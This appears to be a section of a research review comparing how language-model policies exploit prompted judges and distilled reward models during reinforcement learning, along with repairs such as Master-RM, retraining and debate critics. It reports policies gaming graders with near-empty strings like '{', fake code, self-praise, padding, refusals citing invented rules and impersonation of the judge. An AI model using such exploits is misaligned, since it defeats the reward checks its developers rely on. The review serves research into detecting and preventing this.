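All 12 cases of exploitation in the main runs were on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, rather than easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Four of the graders were tested in 12 matched pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the grader on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and in no pair did it exploit the grader only on the easy ones.

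The graders were no easier to fool on hard problems. Early in training, they accepted 14.7% of the trick outputs on both sets. The difference lay in how much each reward was worth. If the grader accepts a share q of a group of eight outputs, GRPO gives each accepted output an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

The 7 appears because the researchers' software divides by the sample standard deviation, which makes advantages slightly smaller than dividing by the population standard deviation would. When a trick is the only accepted output in its group of eight, q is 1/8 and the advantage is 2.47. When the grader accepts six of the eight, q is 3/4 and the advantage is 0.54, so the same trick with the same reward changes the policy more than four times as strongly in the first group. In the runs, the advantage was on average about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones, because the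 most vulnerable graders accepted around a fifth of all outputs on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones.

Failed attempts at a trick also affect whether it spreads. A rejected output has an advantage of −0.35 in the first group (q = 1/8) and −1.62 in the second (q = 3/4). A trick that works 60% of the time therefore gains about 1.34 per attempt in the first group but loses about 0.32 in the second. On easy problems, the policy's honest attempts are often accepted, so a trick must be accepted even more often to gain an advantage. Some tricks on these problems had exposures of up to 9.4 and still did not spread.

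The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. But *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a similar pattern in programming, where a policy that could not earn enough reward by solving the tasks started rewriting the tests that graded it.

This complicates comparisons between graders. If a prompted judge is exploited on competition mathematics and a reward model is not exploited on easy exercises, the only relevant difference may be how much reward the policy could get by solving the problems correctly.

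### The same policies against different graders

Exposure helps explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited the fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge but not its untrained version. When Lyu and colleagues tested individual strings, the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the untrained one on 13%. For "Thought process:", the rates were 61% and 37%.

They then trained the same three seeded policies against both judges and two other graders. The table shows each grader's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers, half of which are correct.

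| Grader | Prompted or trained | Accuracy | Runs with exploitation on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 1.5B judge | Prompted | 93.3% | 1 of 3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | Trained | 97.9% | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Prompted | 96.7% | 3 of 3 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | Trained | 98.5% | 0 of 3 |

Because the starting policies were the same, differences in propensity can't explain these results. The untrained judge was the least accurate of the four, but policies exploited it less often than two of the others. It failed once, against the only version of the policy in which any trick had an exposure above 1.92 with this judge. In that version, "Thought process:" had the 4% dose.

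Neither type of grader was consistently safer. Of the two prompted judges, one failed in every run and the other failed in one run. Of the two trained graders, one failed in every run and the other never failed.

### Planting the weakness in the judge

Unlike Lyu and colleagues, who put known tricks into the policy, Wang and colleagues put known biases into the judge. In their CHERRL environment, one prompted Qwen3.5-27B judge scored a Qwen3-4B policy's outputs against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 for the planted feature. The researchers tried four features on each of two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions.

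The table shows when hacking began in each case, along with an odds ratio. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor outputs during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor outputs.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset on VerInstruct | Odds ratio | Onset on HealthBench | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 | Step 91 | 0.91 |
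| Warm or polite phrases | Never | Not reported | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| A fixed three-part structure | Step 301 | 0.86 | Never | Not reported |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | Step 460 | 0.57 |

The bonus was the same size in every run, but the onset of exploitation ranged from step 68 to step 478, and the policy never exploited two of the eight biases. Wang and colleagues suggest that those two features were too rare in their datasets for the policy to discover in time, and that it might have found them with longer training. This fits the idea of exposure, because a policy can't learn from a bonus it never receives.

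The odds ratios help explain onset in a way that exposure does not. The honest part of the reward makes a feature less common if it tends to accompany poor work and more common if it tends to accompany good work, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. Self-praise had the lowest odds ratio on both datasets and the latest onset. However, this pattern rests on six runs, and Gupta and Joshi count CHERRL among the results that depend on a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

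Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 brought the onset forward from step 133 to step 70 for particular words on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for the three-part structure on VerInstruct. Both shifts are small compared with the gap of more than 350 steps between self-praise and particular words when the bonus was the same.

A policy that has discovered a bias may still exploit it slowly because it has trouble producing the rewarded feature. In most runs, the feature spread quickly after onset, but the three-part structure took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs, whatever the size of the bonus. Qwen3-4B produced this structure only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

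### When frequent rewards are not enough

A policy can stop using a trick even after the trick has earned it many rewards. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an exact checker for arithmetic problems. In one set of experiments, the checker accepted any output that contained a chosen phrase, even if the answer was wrong.

Two of the phrases were about equally associated with wrong answers at the start, but the policy, OLMo3-7B, used "reason step by" in 12.8% of its outputs and "let me verify" in 5.9%. When rewarded for "reason step by", the policy learned to repeat its instructions without answering, and its accuracy fell to 2%. It dropped "let me verify" even when rewarded for it, learned the arithmetic, and reached 89% accuracy, compared with about 93% under a correct checker.

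With 256 outputs per step, outputs containing "let me verify" received around 15 rewards a step, far above the level of 1.92 in Lyu and colleagues' runs. The difference may be that their tricks replaced the whole answer, so rewarding a trick strengthened only the trick. When a phrase appears inside a long solution, the reward also strengthens everything around it, including the habits that lead to right or wrong answers. Exposure is therefore likely to be a better predictor for short, empty answers than for a tone or a turn of phrase.

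Egashira and colleagues also varied how reliably the checker accepted a trick. When it always accepted outputs containing the word "python", the policies began writing fake code with invented results, and their accuracy collapsed. When it accepted them only half the time, the policies stopped exploiting the error. These policies started at about 20% accuracy and could reach about 90%, so honest answers probably soon received more reward on average than a trick that worked half the time.

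One of their comparisons shows that removing errors can make a checker worse. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low kept the policy at a mediocre level. When the researchers made the checker tolerate errors in only one direction, it made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies trained against it ended up less accurate, apparently because the remaining errors all pushed them the same way.

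### Would policies find these weaknesses without seeding?

Seeding shows that propensity matters, but not how often policies discover such tricks by themselves. In the main runs, tricks replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would leave in by accident. All the runs used one small policy and 14 known tricks. Without seeding, the same policy produced only five tricks in 76,800 outputs against the fine-tuned judge and never exploited it.

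Longer training can partly make up for a policy's low propensity to produce a trick. Huang and colleagues' larger, unseeded policy found "{", but only after about 3.7 million outputs. At the smaller policy's natural rate of about one trick in 9,200 outputs, that many outputs would have contained around 400 tricks. This comparison between different models is rough, but it suggests that a 300-step run is too short to show that a policy won't exploit a rare weakness.

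Ordinary training data can also teach a policy to hack. Gupta and Joshi describe *Countdown-Code* (2026), which fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The self-praising policy in *OPD Before RL* may be another example.

Some weaknesses don't need seeding. In Wang's experiments, the judges accepted many ordinary wrong solutions, which a weak policy produces constantly. Wang also tested whether measurements taken before training could predict the pace of hacking for three new judges, but the result was inconclusive. *SimHack* (2026) argues that the starting policy alone isn't enough to predict when hacking begins, because the same policy starts to hack at very different times under different training recipes.

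### Rare flaws and common ones

A grader with many flaws can go unexploited for longer than a grader with few if the policy rarely triggers them, while a single flaw is enough if the policy triggers it often. For example, the prompted Qwen3.6-35B judge in Lyu and colleagues' experiments accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but almost no other trick. They correctly predicted that the version of the policy with the lowest dose of "{" would not exploit this judge.

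The exposure formula assumes a grader that accepts or rejects, so it doesn't apply directly to a distilled reward model that outputs a continuous score, but similar reasoning does. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates long answers. Outputs for the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so almost every group gives the policy a chance to exploit the error. GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within the group, which can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. A prompted judge that obeys fake system messages has a more alarming flaw, but a policy may never write such a message.

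Prompted judges overrate fluent wrong answers and unnecessary detail, which policies produce from the first step. The judges would take longer to exploit if their flaws mostly involved unusual outputs, but they don't. The number of tricks that fool each grader is therefore a poor guide to which will fail first. A more useful test would have both the judge and the reward model distilled from it score a sample of the starting policy's outputs, then measure how often each rates a poor output above a good one for the same prompt.

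## Do larger judges hold out longer?

Within one model family, larger prompted judges usually take longer to exploit, and policies end up fooling them less often. But no size has proved immune, and some tricks work better on larger judges.

Larger judges should hold out longer because larger models are generally better at mathematics, so they are likely to catch more of the mistakes in fluent wrong solutions.

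### Eight judges on school mathematics

Wang trained two policies, Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against prompted judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the policies solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems respectively. The judges had no answer key and answered yes or no without reasoning. Each of the 12 pairings of judge and policy had two to four runs, for a total of 42.

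In the table, onset is the step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.3, and plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150. A dash means Wang did not test the pairing.

| Judge | Onset, 0.5B policy | Plateau, 0.5B policy | Onset, 1.5B policy | Plateau, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14 | 0.98 | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17 | 0.82 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 | 0.37 | 45 | 0.41 |
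| Llama-3.2-3B | 19 | 0.83 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 0.67 | – | – |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13 | 0.99 | – | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | – | – | 18 | 0.98 |

In every family, the larger judge had the lower plateau. The evidence is strongest for Qwen2.5, because the two Llama judges and the two OLMo judges differ in release as well as size.

Larger judges mostly delayed onset only slightly. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the larger Llama and OLMo judges held out about four steps longer than the smaller ones. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge held out three steps longer than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which could be chance. Only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge held out much longer, and the policy trained against it still passed the threshold after only about 3,100 outputs. A developer who plans to train for hundreds of steps would benefit more from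 a larger judge's lower plateau than from its later onset.

The difference in plateau affected the policies' accuracy. Late in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 99% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, the 3-billion-parameter judge 86% and the 7-billion-parameter judge 47%. By step 150, that policy's accuracy had fallen from 33% to 9% with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and to 25% with the 3-billion-parameter judge, but it was still 33% with the 7-billion-parameter judge.

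The 7-billion-parameter judge did no visible harm, but it didn't improve either policy much. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for matching the answer key instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so the judge may not be the reason it made little progress.

A fooled fraction that seems to have levelled off at a low value by step 150 might also still be rising slowly. One run against the 7-billion-parameter judge continued to step 250 without the fraction reaching 0.5, which suggests that it had levelled off. Against the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, however, the fraction kept rising after step 150.

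The mistakes that the largest Qwen judge missed were not especially subtle. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge scored this answer 0.82 out of 1. Wang examined 40 accepted answers for each Qwen2.5 judge. The first error was an arithmetic slip in 10 of them for the smallest judge, 12 for the middle one and 9 for the largest. The largest judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but their errors were of much the same kind.

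### Size matters less than ability

Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the plateau with the smaller policy was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. The OLMo judge did no better than a Qwen judge less than half its size.

The judges' ability before training explains part of this spread. Wang measures it by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect judgement). On the smaller policy's answers, the AUC was 0.885 for the Qwen judge, 0.842 for Llama and 0.829 for OLMo, so the better judges had the lower plateaus. Over all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and plateau was −0.69. This estimate is rough because there are so few pairings, and its 95% interval is −0.94 to −0.14.

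AUC does not fully explain how long a judge holds out. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B both had an AUC of about 0.70 on the larger policy's answers, but the policy passed the onset threshold at step 18 with the Qwen judge and at step 34 with the Llama judge. Its plateau was 0.98 with the Qwen judge and 0.80 with the Llama judge.

The evidence relating ability to plateau also comes only from prompted judges. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the same model without fine-tuning, but the policy exploited it more readily. A developer therefore can't assume that the more accurate of two distilled reward models will hold out longer.

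### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by a team at Scale AI, compares a weak and a strong prompted judge on questions without answer keys. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge wrote a short explanation and a verdict for every criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. The team did two runs for each subject with the same training settings, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with gpt-oss-120b.

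The gold measure was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 10 points, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%.

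| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.319, at step 350 |
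| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |
| Growth in response length, medical | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as judge, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the whole panel rejected. This share counts only new credit, so it may have risen partly because the policy had fewer real improvements left to make. But the policy also got worse on outside measures. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics that was not used in training, started at 0.214, peaked at step 200, and then lost about a fifth of the gain. With gpt-oss-120b as judge, the score peaked later and higher, and then hardly fell.

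This comparison is more about the judges' strength than their size. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, and gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, so the two differ in more than scale. Among the other candidate judges, gpt-oss-20b agreed with the panel on 90% of the medical criteria, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62%.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. About a third of the wrong credits went to responses that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, and another fifth went to responses that were merely on the right topic. As with the Qwen judges in mathematics, the stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake less often. A reward model distilled from gpt-oss-120b's verdicts would presumably learn some of these mistakes.

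The exploitation rate for gpt-oss-120b may be somewhat overestimated, because the panel can be wrong. In a comparison with medical and science experts, gpt-oss-120b matched the experts' verdicts about as well as the panel's members did. GPT-4o-mini scored 4 to 6 points lower on that test, a modest difference considering how far apart the training runs ended.

A developer with a weak judge could try to stop training before the damage, but the training reward doesn't show when to stop. In both runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward was still at or near its highest point at the end. The policy's own probabilities gave a better signal. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two sets of probabilities drew closer while the policy was improving and stopped doing so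 within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Stopping there would have limited the loss but would not have made up for the weaker judge. At step 200, when the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini was at its best on HealthBench, the policy trained with the stronger judge was already slightly ahead.

### A strong judge does not complete an incomplete rubric

A stronger judge reduces the harm, but even gpt-oss-120b can't penalise faults that a rubric leaves out. GPT-5.4 rated the policies' overall quality from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics. Training against GPT-4o-mini lowered the rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training against gpt-oss-120b lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. Judges without the rubric preferred the original policy to the one trained against gpt-oss-120b in medicine. Even in the science run with gpt-oss-120b, the best of the four, the trained policy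 won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

During the strong judge's medical run, the share of criteria met rose from 28% to 43% for those that required something to be included, but fell from 52% to 50% for those that required something to be correct or absent. The average response nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

HealthBench may understate this problem because, like the training rubrics, it gives most of its weight (about three-quarters) to whether a response includes particular content. When the panel's models judged responses to HealthBench questions without a rubric, they rated the trained policy 0.24 points lower overall than the original, although the trained policy's HealthBench score had risen by almost half. Some of the strong judge's apparent advantage on the benchmark could therefore come from the same habit of adding material.

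### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy?

If a judge resists exploitation only while it is more capable than the policy, developers have to keep replacing it with stronger judges as the policy improves. If its resistance depends only on its own ability, they can keep using a judge that is good enough.

Kenton and colleagues favour the second view. They argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, and they found that weakening a judge sped up hacking. But weakening a judge reduces both its ability and its lead over the policy, so that result fits either view.

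Wang tried to separate the two by comparing pairings in which the judge with the larger lead was the less able judge. The measure of the lead is

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The lead is logit(0.844) − logit(0.33), or 2.40, for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and 1.49 for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge. The first policy reached the onset threshold 2.6 times sooner, at step 17 instead of step 45, and its plateau was twice as high. It had also moved less far from its starting point at onset, with a KL distance of 5 to 7 nats compared with 14 to 16 for the second policy. If the lead determined how long a judge holds out, the first judge should have held out at least as long as the second.

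In a second comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its policy again failed sooner. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge led the smaller policy by 1.76 and failed at step 14, while the 3-billion-parameter judge led the larger policy by 0.99 and failed at step 23.

These comparisons count against the gap as the main cause, but the 12 pairings can't settle the question. Accuracy is constant for any one policy, so the formula ranks the judges in the same order as AUC does. The two explanations' predictions differ only across policies, and there were only two policies. Onset had a correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.00 to 0.91. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the pairings as independent when many share a judge or a policy.

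The experiment also barely tests the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception paired Qwen3-0.6B with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but that judge could solve about as many problems as the policy. It failed at about the same step as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. Both plateaus were close to 1, so the smaller judge could not have done visibly worse.

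Evidence from larger policies also suggests that the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy. The Scale AI team repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as judge and Qwen2.5 policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies were better at the task, judging by the panel's higher scores. But the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points with all three sizes of policy. If the judge's lead mattered most, the stronger policies should have exploited the judge more.

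*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that provided a useful reward even though it was worse than the policy at solving the problems. The judge was GPT-4o, prompted to assess solutions to integration problems without an answer key. GPT-4o scores 42% on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs, began at 50% and reached 67%.

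On this task, however, the ability to solve integrals is a poor measure of the ability to judge solutions, because anyone can check an integral by differentiating it. GPT-4o may well have been better at checking the policy's answers than the policy was at finding them. The researchers also stopped the run because of its cost, while the policy was still improving, so they could not have seen an exploit that would have appeared later.

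They report that GPT-4o resisted hacking better than Qwen judges and depended less on the wording of its prompt, but they give no figures for the comparison. The small judge failed on another task, Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A frozen Qwen2.5-7B judged a policy that started from the same model, under four prompts. The policy exploited the judge under three of them. Under the most explicit prompt, the policy improved as much as one trained with an exact checker. So on this task, the most explicit prompt was enough to protect a small judge, at least for the length of the run.

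A clearer test would train policies of many sizes against the same judges, including some that can judge the answers much better than the judges can. No experiment in this group does that.

### What does size add to a trained grader?

A larger prompted judge usually has better judgement, whereas size may help a distilled grader by making it imitate the labelling model more closely. Closer imitation removes errors added in fitting but leaves the errors in the labels.

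In Raychev and colleagues' creative writing experiments, size helped trained graders. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, discriminative graders kept getting more useful as they grew past the policy's size. Graders that reasoned first benefited less consistently. These results show how good the policies became by the gold measure, not when hacking began.

More training did not have the same effect as more parameters. Raychev and colleagues trained policies using versions of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader saved at several points in its training. Some of the earlier versions produced better policies than the final version, even though the final version agreed more often with the gold measure on human-written stories.

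In open-ended chat, policies also took longer to hack the larger discriminative graders, but they hacked even the one with 14 billion parameters. Wang cites earlier work that found less exploitation of larger reward models. So larger size seems to help both kinds of grader, although no experiment has varied the size of both a prompted judge and a reward model distilled from it.

Developers who can't afford a large judge may be able to improve a small one by giving it criteria. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* reports that a frozen judge with only 0.6 billion parameters can give a useful reward if another model writes good criteria for each question. By contrast, Wang's judge of the same size had no criteria and ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers. The paper's result doesn't show how long a small judge with criteria would resist exploitation, though.

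### Large judges that policies still fooled

Some tricks, however, fool larger judges more often than smaller ones. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the prompted Qwen2.5-72B accepted near-empty answers more than five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B, and a policy exploited that weakness in training.

This is consistent with the results from Wang's Qwen2.5 judges, because the policies there won with fluent wrong solutions. Catching a mistake in a solution takes mathematical skill, which generally improves with model size, but rejecting a blank answer takes none, so there is less reason to expect a larger model to do it better. A developer who moves to a larger judge may therefore be better protected against plausible mistakes and more exposed to empty answers. A simple rule can reject most empty answers, so moving to the larger judge is probably still worthwhile.

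Larger judges from other families can share a judge's weaknesses. Zhou trained a Qwen model against its own verdicts, which made its wrong answers more convincing both to itself and to Gemma-3-12B, a model three times as large.

In Wang's experiments, exploits transferred better when they had first fooled a stronger judge. Llama-3.2-3B rescored wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly worked on Llama, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. A negative value means that Llama accepted fewer of these answers than of ordinary wrong ones. For answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges, the fraction was between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of these were correct answers that the scoring program had misread. A stronger judge may filter out the mistakes that only a weak judge would accept and leave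 those that fool many models. If so, hacking of a large judge would be less common but harder to detect with a second judge.

The strongest evidence that larger judges can also be exploited comes from the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that refused requests by citing invented rules. It fooled both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, although gpt-oss-120b remained reliable as the strong judge in the medical and science runs.

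Gpt-oss-120b may have looked much safer in the medical experiment than in the Llama experiment partly because the medical runs were shorter. They ended before step 500, whereas the Llama policy's scores began to climb steeply only between steps 700 and 1,000. This comparison is rough because a step covers a different number of outputs in each experiment. The rubrics may also have helped, since a refusal meets few criteria that ask for specific facts. But a flat exploitation rate over a few hundred steps doesn't rule out an exploit that a policy would take much longer to develop.

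## Can either kind be repaired, and does repair favour one of them?

Developers have repaired both kinds of grader well enough to delay exploitation, and in some experiments to prevent it for the length of the run. Further training suits a distilled reward model, which is already a trained model. Providing extra information at judging time mostly suits a prompted judge, which can use any text in its prompt. Developers can also restrain the policy instead of changing the grader, which works with either kind.

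The cheapest repair is to reword the judge's prompt, but this did not stop gpt-oss-120b from accepting the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

### Teaching a grader to reject empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which reports how a policy fooled a prompted Qwen2.5-72B with near-empty answers, also describes a repair. The researchers started with the roughly 160,000 Qwen2.5-72B verdicts used to train Multi-sub RM. They then had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the underlying questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically just states what needs to be found, and labelled it as an incorrect answer. They fine-tuned 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models on the combined data and called the results Master-RMs.

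The two Master-RMs are distilled graders that learned most of their verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B and give them without reasoning. Across five sets of questions, the smaller Master-RM accepted ten near-empty answers 0.1% of the time on average and the larger one 0.8%, compared with 66.8% for the prompted Qwen2.5-72B, which is bigger than both. The smaller Master-RM also agreed with human annotators on ordinary answers as well as GPT-4o did, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything.

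The ten test answers did not appear in the training data, but several are opening phrases much like the truncated solutions. A policy in training may well find something less similar.

### Does the training cover new tricks?

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched automatically for other short strings that judges accept as correct answers. The table compares three graders with 7 billion parameters. For the known answers, it gives the average acceptance rate. For the new strings, it gives the share of problems on which at least one string from a large collection worked, as a range over four question sets. The figures for the new strings are naturally higher because only one string has to work on each problem.

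| Grader | Training for grading | Known near-empty answers | New strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 12.6% | 79% to 100% |
| Multi-sub RM | Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts | 1.1% | 2% to 11% |
| Master-RM | The same verdicts and truncated answers | 0.1% | 2% to 10% |

The truncated answers removed most of the remaining weakness to known phrases but made almost no difference against the new strings. Nearly all of the protection against the new strings seems to come from ordinary distillation. However, the comparison favours the two distilled graders, because Li and colleagues searched for strings that fool Qwen2.5-7B but tested the distilled graders only on strings found with other models. A search aimed at Master-RM might find more that fool it.

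Gupta and Joshi point out that Master-RM has been tested only offline, so we don't know how long it would resist exploitation by a policy being trained against it.

Li and colleagues tested a similar repair in training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B, which they had been using as a prompted judge, on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the rest included the new strings and realistic wrong answers. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against each version of the judge, in ten runs of 8,000 outputs per dataset. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers. With the original judge, five runs collapsed on MATH, a set of competition problems, and three on GSM8K. No runs collapsed on either dataset with the repaired judge.

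Most of the wrong answers that the original judge accepted were empty. The policies had found this exploit themselves, and it was not among the strings that Li and colleagues had collected. Yet the repair reduced the number of accepted empty answers from 11,594 to 74, so it worked on at least one exploit outside that collection. The repair also turned the prompted judge into a trained grader, so this is more a success for training than for prompted judges.

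A good result on a static test again did not guarantee safety in training. General-verifier, the fine-tuned reasoning grader from the mathematics experiments, accepted a new string on less than 4% of problems, but all five runs that used it for reward collapsed. When a solution stopped before reaching an answer, general-verifier generated one in its own reasoning and marked the solution correct. Master-RM's truncated examples target a similar failure, but Li and colleagues report no training run against Master-RM.

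The variety of the training examples can matter more than their number. Li and colleagues tried to repair Omni-Judge, another fine-tuned grader, using 265 strings of nine kinds, two of which made up most of the collection. When they sampled the strings without regard to kind, the repaired grader accepted 32% of unfamiliar strings, slightly more than the 30% accepted before the repair. Giving all nine kinds equal weight reduced this to 10%.

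### Retraining a reward model on fresh outputs

Lists of tricks are less useful for a reward model with a continuous score, because its errors may be slight biases towards a certain length or tone. The reward model also goes stale as the policy changes, so developers usually repair it by generating new pairs of outputs from the current policy, using the labelling model to choose between them, refitting the reward model, and resuming training.

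In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how well this works over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human annotators and labelled pairs of responses from a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, fitted a reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters with the Bradley-Terry loss, and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

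Exploitation tended to decrease from round to round, and the labelling model's scores for the policies rose. For most versions, the gains became small after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Fitting each new reward model to the preferences from all rounds so far gave by far the best results. Restarting the policy from its original weights in each round was also a safe choice, because policies that kept their weights often failed to recover from exploits they had learned early.

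The same model provided the labels and served as the gold measure, so the experiment shows that retraining reduces errors added in fitting, but it can't show whether retraining reduces errors copied from the labels.

Hong and colleagues updated their reward model, VerifyRM, continuously instead of in rounds. With the frozen version, training had collapsed at around step 120. The updates prevented the collapse and kept the reward around 0.5, but accuracy finished at 58.05%, only about as high as the frozen reward model's policy had reached before it collapsed.

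Retraining can also fail. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes policies for clinical counselling and creative writing that exploited a preference reward model. The researchers retrained the reward model on the exploits they had found, but this did not prevent hacking, and the model's test accuracy hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

Their own method, Dynalize, worked better. It keeps the reward model and adds penalties for particular behaviours, which it discovers and updates while the policy trains. Policies could train for longer and wrote better responses by the end. Dynalize can penalise a behaviour only after it appears in the policy's outputs, so it limits hacking but doesn't stop it from starting. The penalties are separate from the reward model, so developers could presumably combine them with a prompted judge too.

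### Giving the judge a critic

Kenton and colleagues tried to help a prompted judge through debate, in which a critic argues against each solution before the judge decides. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. The judge could solve about 67% of the AIME-style problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

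In the baseline, the judge received the problem and the policy's solution but not the answer key. In debate, the policy model also wrote a critique under a different prompt, and the judge received it along with the solution. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critique earned 1 − r, and both rewards trained the same model.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. It reached 77.3% with training on the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the no-critic and answer-key results.

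The effect on the judge was larger. Without the critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key declined steadily, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's visible assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, the policy's accuracy held near its peak, and impersonation did not become the norm.

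Slower training may explain part of the delay. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. By the same step, the debate policy had therefore had less training in winning the judge's approval.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The policy then exploited it sooner. Adding the critic helped, and letting the policy reply to the critique helped more, bringing accuracy almost to the level of the standard judge with a critic. The reply did not help with the standard judge.

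### When the critic exploits the judge

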